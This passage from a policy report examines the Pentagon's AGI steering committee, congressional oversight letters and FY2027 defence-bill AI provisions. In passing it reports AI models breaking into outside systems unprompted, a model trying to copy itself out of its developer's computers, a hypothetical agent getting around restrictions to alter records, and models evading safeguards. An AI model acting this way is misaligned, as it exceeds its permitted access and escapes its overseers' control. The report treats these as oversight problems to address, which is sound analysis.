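On 14 May, six weeks after the deadline, two officials whom the law puts on the committee testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee. They were Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) described the department's AI strategy, seven fast-moving projects and plans for large data centres on federal land, but mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. This is only weak evidence that Stanley was not helping to write the department's AGI policy, because officials use such statements mainly to defend their budgets. But if he had been, he would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

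In *Science and Technology Posture*, Michael (2026) told the subcommittee that his office's mandate was "not to produce white papers or to admire small-scale pilot programs". He wanted results that troops could use in battle. A report to Congress on AGI is close to what most people would call a white paper, and his office is one of the few in the Pentagon with the technical staff to write it.

According to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, no member asked about the steering committee for at least the first 70 minutes. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked about a biotechnology office that the same defence act had created. Michael replied that the office had a leader and sat under the deputy secretary, and that congressional staff had received its draft charter for comment. She then asked about guidelines on the ethical use of biotechnology, which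 the act also required, and Michael said he would find out their status. Her two brief questions put the department's progress on the office, and Michael's uncertainty about the guidelines, on the public record. A similar question about section 1535 should have been easy for the department to answer, because the deputy secretary also co-chairs the steering committee.

In his statement for the hearing, Michael reported that two weeks earlier the department had announced agreements with eight American companies to supply AI for its Secret and Top Secret networks. Officials were therefore choosing suppliers for these networks nine months before the committee's policy on advanced systems was due. This broke no rule, since the policy concerns systems more advanced than existing ones. But the department will probably use the same contracts and connections for later models, and changing them after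 the policy arrives would cost more.

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, asked about the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders find and select targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers individual weapons, and she asked why there was no equivalent for AI that shapes decisions earlier on. Stanley answered that the rules on lethal force were robust and older than any use of AI, and that the department viewed AI "as any other technology". He said Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Section 1535 calls for guardrails written specifically for advanced AI, and Stanley's answer suggests that he, a member of the committee, may doubt the department needs them.

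### How often the committee has to meet

The committee must meet at least once every three months. If this means that no more than three months may pass before the first meeting or between later ones, the table shows the minimum number of meetings the law requires by 31 January 2027, when the report is due.

| Committee set up on | If it met the same day | If it waited three months |
|---|---|---|
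| 1 April 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 July 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 October 2026 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 December 2026 | 1 | 0 |

If Hegseth set up the committee in November or later, he missed the April deadline, and the committee might not have to meet before its report is due.

The members can meet every week, and would have good reason to if the committee started late. On the minimum schedule, the last meeting in the first three rows falls on New Year's Day. By then, officials should already be checking the draft for classified information, since the department has to publish the unclassified part. A committee that started on time and met straight away would therefore have about three meetings to shape its findings on that schedule. If each meeting lasted two hours, the members would have one hour for each of their six tasks.

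Section 1535 provides no staff, so it matters which office lends people to do most of the work. An office responsible for buying AI quickly will probably draft a different report from one responsible for testing it. Michael is in a strong position to influence the report because Hegseth has placed Stanley's office under him, along with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Congress listed Michael's post and Stanley's separately, presumably expecting two opinions, but at least two of the committee's statutory seats now belong to officials in the same chain of command.

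The committee continues for 11 months after the report, until 31 December 2027, with nothing further to deliver. It would have to meet three more times in that period if it kept to the same quarterly schedule. Basumallik and colleagues think its work in these months could affect the Pentagon more in the long term than the report itself, but they expect that Congress will have to prompt that work with letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

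### The team that assesses AI models

Congress made different arrangements in section 1533 of the same act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The section requires the Pentagon to form a team under Stanley to assess the AI models it uses, and sets four milestones. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each one.

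| Milestone | Deadline | Briefing due, if the milestone is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the team | 1 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Choose offices to lead on particular uses of AI | 1 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the framework for assessing models | 1 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Assess the major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |

The committees should therefore have heard about the assessment team twice by the day they receive the AGI report. An early briefing is especially useful because members can find out who is in charge while they can still object. Congress also required the secretary to choose another office in the department to take over the team's duties when the team closes at the end of 2030, and to report on that office's work for three years. The steering committee has no successor, so its policies could lose their sponsor when it closes.

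Under section 1533, the 30 days for a briefing run from the completion of a milestone, not from its deadline. If the Pentagon never sets up the team, it never owes the first briefing, and members hear nothing when they most need to. A better rule would require a briefing by a fixed date whether or not the work is finished, as the next section of the act does for secure environments in which staff can experiment with AI. Basumallik and colleagues record that the task force for that project had the same deadline as the steering committee, 1 April 2026, but had to brief the defence committees by 1 August.

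Even the assessments due by January 2028 will leave out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research and testing, because the definition of a major system excludes them. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. An experimental cyber model used by 40 specialists, for example, could not be subject to the compulsory assessment. The steering committee could cover such systems in its policy. A member of Congress could ask Stanley how the two groups divide the work, which would be a good way to find out whether they have spoken to each other.

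### Senator Banks's letters

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee on 3 March 2026, before the deadline. He asked for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days, or by 2 May. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, includes the full letter.

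Banks suggested six subjects, nearly all about China. He wanted to know which companies, scientists and suppliers of computing power matter most to Chinese AI, and how Chinese leaders think about AGI and superintelligence. He asked how the security practices of Chinese developers compare with those of American companies, and how China might sabotage American AI development. He also asked whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre from signs such as its power use, cooling or chip supply.

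The remaining subject was "rapid capability amplification", in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement. Banks asked whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the Pentagon would know if China were close to it. Section 1535 does not mention this possibility, though it would affect any forecast of when AGI might arrive.

Several of these questions closely resemble tasks in Representative Moolenaar's section of the House defence bill. Negotiators had left that section out of the final act three months earlier. Banks could not restore the tasks by letter, but he could ask for the same information. He also made some of his questions hard to answer vaguely. One asked for the department's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, including the computing power used to train them, so an official could either give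 a number or admit that the department did not have one.

Neither Banks nor the Pentagon appears to have published a reply. The department may have given the briefing anyway, since staff briefings are usually private and Basumallik and colleagues did not report in July whether it had happened. The letter brought the committee some publicity, including an article in Axios.

Banks addressed his next letter to the secretaries of the treasury, commerce and state and two White House officials, but not to Hegseth. The copy published by Punchbowl News (2026) is dated 14 May, the day of the House hearing. Banks was responding to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials that spring. He argued that AI able to outperform people at AI research might be the most important threshold, and that America had to reach it before China. He also wrote that there were "unresolved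 questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI under control (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026).

Banks asked the five officials when companies should have to report to the government, for example if China stole a model or a model tried to copy itself out of a company's computers. He also asked what would happen if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, to stop sharing information voluntarily. The question was fair, since the administration was relying on voluntary agreements, and it was harder to dismiss as opposition because Banks is a Republican.

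After a further letter in June, Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August about unreleased AI models. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person telling it to, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own system was responsible. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Banks argued that rules based on testing a product before its release miss dangers that appear while a company is still using the model internally (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He asked when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially and how well they protected unreleased models from theft, and he again requested a briefing within 60 days.

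Unreleased models are the steering committee's best available evidence of what comes next. A forecast based on products already on sale would be out of date before the committee finished it.

Banks's letters show how one legislator can keep a duty from being neglected. A letter has no legal force, but it gives officials a deadline, and anyone inside the Pentagon who wants the committee to work can show it to a reluctant superior. A senator on the Armed Services Committee can also follow up an unanswered letter with a question at a hearing or a stricter provision in the next defence bill. The electromagnetic pulse commission likewise owed much of its influence to a few members of Congress who kept asking about it.

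However, the method depends on that legislator's attention. Banks was asking about dangers that the steering committee's members are supposed to study, but he sent his letters of May and August to officials who do not run the committee. Democrats won the Senate in November, so he will be in the minority from January. He can still write letters, but a Democratic chair will decide whether to hold a hearing on the report.

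### Preparation or formality

Basumallik and colleagues note that similar groups have spurred Pentagon work on software and autonomous systems, so the committee could do the same for advanced AI. It could also become the formality they warn about, meeting the requirements for its report but putting off the difficult disagreements.

The little public evidence points towards the second outcome. On 9 January, three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. Under section 1535, the committee has to weigh those risks while serving under a secretary who has already stated his conclusion. In September Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according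 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He also acknowledged that any new technology carries risks. His remarks don't show that he would neglect the committee, since an official can favour speed and still want good tests.

On 30 September Hegseth announced another study for the department, Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* reported. Project Meridian is a 120-day review of emerging technologies and future warfare, led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. It should finish on about 28 January, three days before the AGI report is due. Hegseth also belongs to the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has its own 120-day deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The three studies could share research, but they will probably compete for the same specialists and the same senior officials'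 attention.

Attendance records would show whether the vice chiefs of the armed services came in person or sent subordinates. A report delivered on time would not, since subordinates can meet a deadline without their superiors. Attendance matters because the vice chiefs could settle disputes over money and staff on the spot, while a colonel sent in a vice chief's place would have to take the question back. Members of Congress could ask for the records without seeing anything secret.

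The text will provide another test. If most of it repeats the January strategy, the committee probably added little, as happened with the Pentagon's 2012 review of roles and missions. New work might include a forecast with probabilities, a disagreement between two offices, or the results of an exercise in which officers tried and failed to shut down an AI system.

The best evidence that the committee matters would be a decision that left somebody worse off, because officials rarely accept losses for the sake of a formality. The committee might delay a popular programme until testers had examined its model, or take money from one service's project to pay for defences against hostile AI. Some of these decisions could appear in the budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February, though the public documents may not explain who made them.

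The months after the report should also be revealing, because a committee that met on 1 January would have to meet again by 1 April 2027, after delivering its only required document. Members of the armed services committees could then ask the deputy secretary who attended and what they decided.

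## The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress was writing its next defence bill while the Pentagon was supposed to be setting up the steering committee. By 4 December 2026, House and Senate negotiators were close to publishing a compromise. The AI measures most likely to be included restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Proposals to give the Pentagon new duties on AGI are much less likely to be included. The bill could still fail to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

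### Six months of votes

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, after a 14-hour session. MeriTalk reported that all the Republicans and several Democrats voted for it, including Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat. Members argued heatedly about the war with Iran before the vote, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee spent a week in closed sessions and approved its own bill on 12 June by 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

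Each bill would authorise about $1.15 trillion. President Trump wanted another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. That request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular spending bill, but by early December the reconciliation plan appeared to have no way forward, Defense Daily's *Officials* reported. If the plan fails, the Pentagon will have to find money for much of that infrastructure elsewhere, whatever the defence bill requires it to do with AI.

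On 14 July a motion to begin debating the Senate's bill failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited Trump's military action involving Iran and the overall size of the bill. The failed vote also held up the bill's AI provisions, although AI was not among his stated reasons.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk reports the vote as 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, but Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212, as did Williams. The official roll call would show the correct count. On either count, the bill would have failed if seven members had switched their votes from yes to no.

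Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Republican leaders therefore have an incentive to finish the bill in December, while they still control its contents.

### The two requests on AGI

In its March letter to senators, With Honor Action supplied statutory text for two provisions on AGI. One would add AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The other would make the department's chief digital and AI officer responsible for preparing for AGI.

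The addition to the China report would require the Pentagon to identify the organisations, researchers, data centres and energy projects that matter most to Chinese progress towards AGI, and to compare that progress with American companies'. The Pentagon would also have to assess China's attempts to acquire foreign chips and model weights, its efforts to prevent a loss of control, and ways to detect or disrupt Chinese projects. It would also judge how well American companies could protect their models from China and other powerful adversaries.

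The draft defines AGI as AI that performs at or above human level in "most cognitive tasks of economic value". After consulting the director of national intelligence, the secretary of defense could also designate a system as AGI if it might substantially alter the balance of power between the two countries. This would let officials respond quickly to a surprise, but an AI system that only finds submarines could then count as AGI, which would make the reports hard to compare from year to year.

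With Honor Action named a bill or a legislator for many of its 20 requests, but not for this one, and no member of Congress appears to have taken it up. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists an extension of the China report until 31 January 2032, but does not mention AGI there or in its list of provisions on cybersecurity, data and AI. Summaries leave out a lot, so the full text or the committee's report language could still refer to AGI.

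The request about the AI officer did find a sponsor in Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed nearly the same text for the House floor on 16 June, less than three months after With Honor Action's letter. Harrigan had also joined Democrat Maggie Goodlander in offering a committee amendment to let the military repair more of its own equipment, the subject of the letter's first request.

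The amendment would change section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act, which governs how the Pentagon coordinates its AI work. With Honor Action's draft cited the wrong subsection and reused letters that the law had already assigned to other duties. Harrigan's version corrects these mistakes, probably with help from the House's drafting lawyers, and keeps almost all of the draft's substance.

It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer, with a long list of tasks:

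- review AI companies' safety frameworks and define levels of AGI by what systems can do, for example in cyberattacks, deception or AI research
- run wargames on AI emergencies and write plans for responding to them, including how to work with AI developers and data-centre companies
- create a team to follow foreign progress and assess adversaries' military AI at least once a year
- work out how to stop dangerous systems from spreading, perhaps by borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets
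- teach all generals, admirals and senior civilian officials about AI, including the problem of controlling it

The officer would also have to assess whether the Pentagon should run its own highly secure AGI project. The US-China commission recommended such a programme in 2024, and Representative Moolenaar proposed studying one in 2025. The idea was rejected, but Harrigan's amendment revives it in a different part of the law.

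Unlike the steering committee, the officer would have to advise Congress as well as the secretary and the president, "including recommendations for legislative action".

The House Rules Committee recommends which amendments may reach the floor, so a filed amendment may never get a vote. MeriTalk describes only a few of the technology provisions in the bill that the House passed, and Harrigan's initiative is not among them. Without a record of its adoption, the initiative is best treated as a proposal.

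### Amending a duty or creating a committee

Congress created a new body through section 1535, whereas the two ideas from With Honor Action would add to work that existing offices already do.

| | Steering committee | Harrigan's change to section 238 | AGI in the China report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Senior officials, at least once a quarter | An existing office, with a new team | The staff who already write the report |
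| Definition of AGI | None in the law | Matches or exceeds human experts in many fields | Human level at most economically valuable mental tasks, or designation by the secretary |
| What Congress receives | One report | A first report within 180 days, another within the next 180, then one a year | A new part of each annual report |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | None | The end date of the China report |

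A new committee can bring together people who would not otherwise have to agree, but somebody has to write its charter, find staff and arrange the first meeting before it can start work.

An existing office has staff, a budget and a boss who expects results. The China report also has a set schedule. If Chinese companies were two years behind in one edition and six months behind in the next, members would notice the change without ordering another study.

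However, an added duty competes with the office's other work. The chief digital and AI officer's main job is to get AI into use quickly, and he cannot order the Army to delay a programme it likes. He also works under Emil Michael, so a warning about moving too fast would have to go through an official whose priority is speed. Harrigan's text would let Congress see some of this, because the officer would have to set measurable goals and explain any he missed.

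The China report has a narrower scope. It could describe a Chinese laboratory in detail without addressing what the Pentagon should do if an American model stopped obeying its operators.

The two approaches would work best together. If Congress enacted Harrigan's amendment in mid-December 2026, the first report under it would be due in mid-June 2027, more than four months after the steering committee's. Another would be due in December, just before the committee closes. The AI officer could then keep the committee's policies up to date, which section 1535 does not assign anyone to do.

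### Keeping a record of failures

The House bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Pentagon would have to identify, track, analyse and fix problems that arise while it develops, tests, buys, deploys or operates AI. Suppose an AI agent at a supply depot gets around a restriction and changes records it was told not to touch. Staff at the depot might just switch it off, but with a department-wide programme, analysts could find out whether other units use the same model and warn them.

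The Senate committee's summary describes a provision that includes a central repository for AI incidents. The provision would also write into law the Pentagon's process for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI, standards for human judgement and testing, and a list of prohibited uses. The secretary can waive the department's own policy on autonomous weapons, but he could not waive a statute unless it allowed him to.

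Other parts of the Senate bill also bear on the subjects in section 1535:

- The Pentagon would build a department-wide system for using AI agents and write security standards for them.
- A senior official would oversee an assessment of whether AI is weakening essential military skills. The results could show whether officers would still notice a bad plan from a machine.

The House committee also wanted a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of new AI models. This framework would be compatible with incident reporting and would make it more urgent, because a department that approves models faster will probably find more of their faults after deployment.

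*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) finds the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate's "more rigid". Field notes that the Senate version restricts travel by some officials until they meet set objectives. Congress could use the same penalty for an overdue report on AGI. The penalty would be petty, but it would affect senior officials because they travel often.

Incident records would give the Pentagon evidence on how often people lose control of AI systems and how easily they regain it. They would arrive too late for the report due on 31 January, because a programme enacted in December could hardly collect much by then, but the steering committee could use them during its remaining 11 months.

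### The October bill on frontier models

Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wanted the Pentagon to demand information from the companies whose models it buys. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

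Companies would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, how they protect their models, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report when a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

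Banks had spent the year writing letters asking for this kind of information, and the bill would turn some of those requests into legal duties. In explaining the bill, Banks emphasised foreign theft and spies inside AI companies, while Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". A bill on insider threats can attract senators with either concern, so it is a sensible way to win support for loss-of-control rules that might not pass alone.

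Unlike Romney's 2024 bill, this one stays largely within the armed services committees' jurisdiction, because it attaches conditions to Pentagon contracts. A company can avoid the conditions by not selling to the Pentagon.

Tying the duty to report to Pentagon deals is a weakness, because a developer without a large enough deal would be exempt, however dangerous its models were. The May agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks left out Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models. The $100 million threshold could also miss a small company with one very capable system.

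Gillibrand (2026) had tried a related idea in June with *S. 4656*, which would have set rules for "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Pentagon. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, contractors would have had 72 hours or seven days to report incidents, depending on the type, and the secretary would have had seven days to notify the armed services committees. That bill had no co-sponsors, so Banks's support for the October version was an advance.

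A milder House proposal, an amendment filed on 18 June with the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the secretary to publish voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and then assess the risks within a year of enactment. The description of Fox's clip *sen jim banks warns of chinese insider threats in us ai labs* refers to a reporting measure that Banks worked on "in the NDAA", so he probably hoped to get his rules into this year's act. By October, the House had passed its bill and the Senate committee had finished its own, so the sponsors needed a floor amendment or the negotiators' agreement. There is no public sign that they got either.

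### Chip exports

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many of the best come from the American company Nvidia. Export rules therefore affect how quickly Chinese companies could build AGI. By July, members of Congress were trying to attach three export bills to the defence bill. The version the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections.

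| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Seek agreement with allies on tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China, then extend American controls to foreign companies |

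The table lists the terms that Eastland reported in early December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An earlier draft of the AI Overwatch Act would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, so the final terms could differ again.

In 2025 negotiators dropped a related bill by Banks, the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese ones. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with White House support. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the company's position then weakened when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. By the same account, he got his job back 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board, and has said that he never believed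 she was a spy.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. His committee oversees export controls, so he could have blocked the bills. Most proposals to regulate AI companies since 2023 had failed because of committee jurisdiction, but it was not an obstacle here once the other committees' leaders agreed.

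Companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not work. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking software, The Standard reported in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. That makes it harder to claim that tracking is impossible, though smugglers may still evade it.

Huang's better argument is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, a Chinese rival, a protected market where it can grow and improve its chips. A Business Times commentary, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, calls this the strongest case against the restrictions. Its weight depends partly on when AGI might arrive. If AGI is 15 years away, Huawei has plenty of time to catch up, and the ban could leave China less dependent on American technology. If it is three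 years away, even a short delay could matter a great deal. Section 1535 calls for the Pentagon to provide this kind of forecast, but Congress will probably vote on the chip restrictions several weeks before receiving it.

### What survives

Without a published compromise, the evidence on which provisions survive comes from unnamed sources and the earlier versions of the bill.

| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
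|---|---|
| Three chip-export bills | Cleared for the final text, according to Eastland's sources |
| AI incident reporting | In the House bill; the Senate committee's bill has a related repository |
| Statutory review of autonomous weapons and AI | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Standards for AI agents | In the Senate committee's bill |
| Faster deployment of AI models | In the House committee's bill |
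| AGI Preparedness Initiative | Filed as a House amendment; no evidence of adoption |
| AGI in the China report | No known sponsor |
| Banks and Gillibrand's reporting rules | Separate Senate bill; no evidence of inclusion |

Incident reporting is the Pentagon measure most likely to become law, because both committees wanted some form of it and the negotiators mainly need to choose between two designs.

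Unlike most AI provisions in defence acts, the chip bills would restrict what private companies can sell. They have little to do with the advice the Pentagon is preparing. Members had already decided that China should not have the chips, and they gained the votes they needed because of the scandal.

### If the bill fails

Government funding expires after 11 December. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that leaders are negotiating an extension into late March, and that Democrats want it to bar federal money for offensive operations against Iran. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that leaders were considering combining the funding and defence bills to help both pass. A combined bill would be harder to vote against, but would make the AI provisions depend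 on a dispute over Iran, as happened in July.

Every unpassed bill dies when this Congress ends on 3 January, along with any provisions in it that both chambers had approved. A provision's sponsor would have to reintroduce it, and the new Democratic leaders could change it or leave it out. They could pass a late bill for fiscal 2027 early in 2027, or put the provision into the fiscal 2028 bill, which would probably not become law until around December 2027.

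Congress also has to leave the president time to act. If it sends Trump the bill after 22 December, the ten days he has to sign or veto it, not counting Sundays, will run beyond the end of this Congress. He could then stop the bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress could not override him.

None of this would cancel the AGI report, because section 1535 is already law. But for at least some months, Congress would be without the new duties and records that could help it judge the report or follow it up.

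### The committees that receive the report

The report is due four weeks after the new Congress meets. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will lead all four committees that receive the report, but will still need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills.

By custom, a committee's senior member from the majority party usually becomes its chair, so Smith will probably chair House Armed Services and Jack Reed will probably return as chairman of the Senate committee. Reed was a sponsor of Romney's bill, so he would be more interested in the report than most chairs, and he could call the deputy secretary to testify about it.

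The timing is awkward because in January new chairs hire staff, assign members to subcommittees and plan their hearings. Some of the new staff may not yet have the clearances to read a classified annex. The Democrats have also promised to investigate Nvidia, AI companies and the administration's chip exports, and those investigations will probably attract more attention than a Pentagon study. But the spring budget hearings would give members a natural occasion to ask about the report.

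Some Democrats think AI needs its own committee. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed a joint panel of both chambers. Under Van Hollen's plan, the existing committees would continue with bills that are nearly ready while the joint panel developed proposals that fall under more than one committee. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House.

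A panel like that would suit a subject as broad as AGI, because it could ask about matters outside the defence committees' jurisdiction and hire staff who understand the technology.

Lau and colleagues note that some incoming chairs have lobbied against a joint committee to protect their own jurisdictions. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposal for a single cyber committee in each chamber met the same kind of resistance and failed. The chairs also have a fair practical objection, because another panel could slow bills they are already working on. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position on a joint committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail. A caucus is an informal group, so it can help write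 a bill but cannot send one to the floor.

Section 1535 does not list an AI committee among the recipients of the AGI report. If Congress creates one in January, its members could read the public part when it is published, but they would have to ask the Pentagon or the defence committees for the classified annex.
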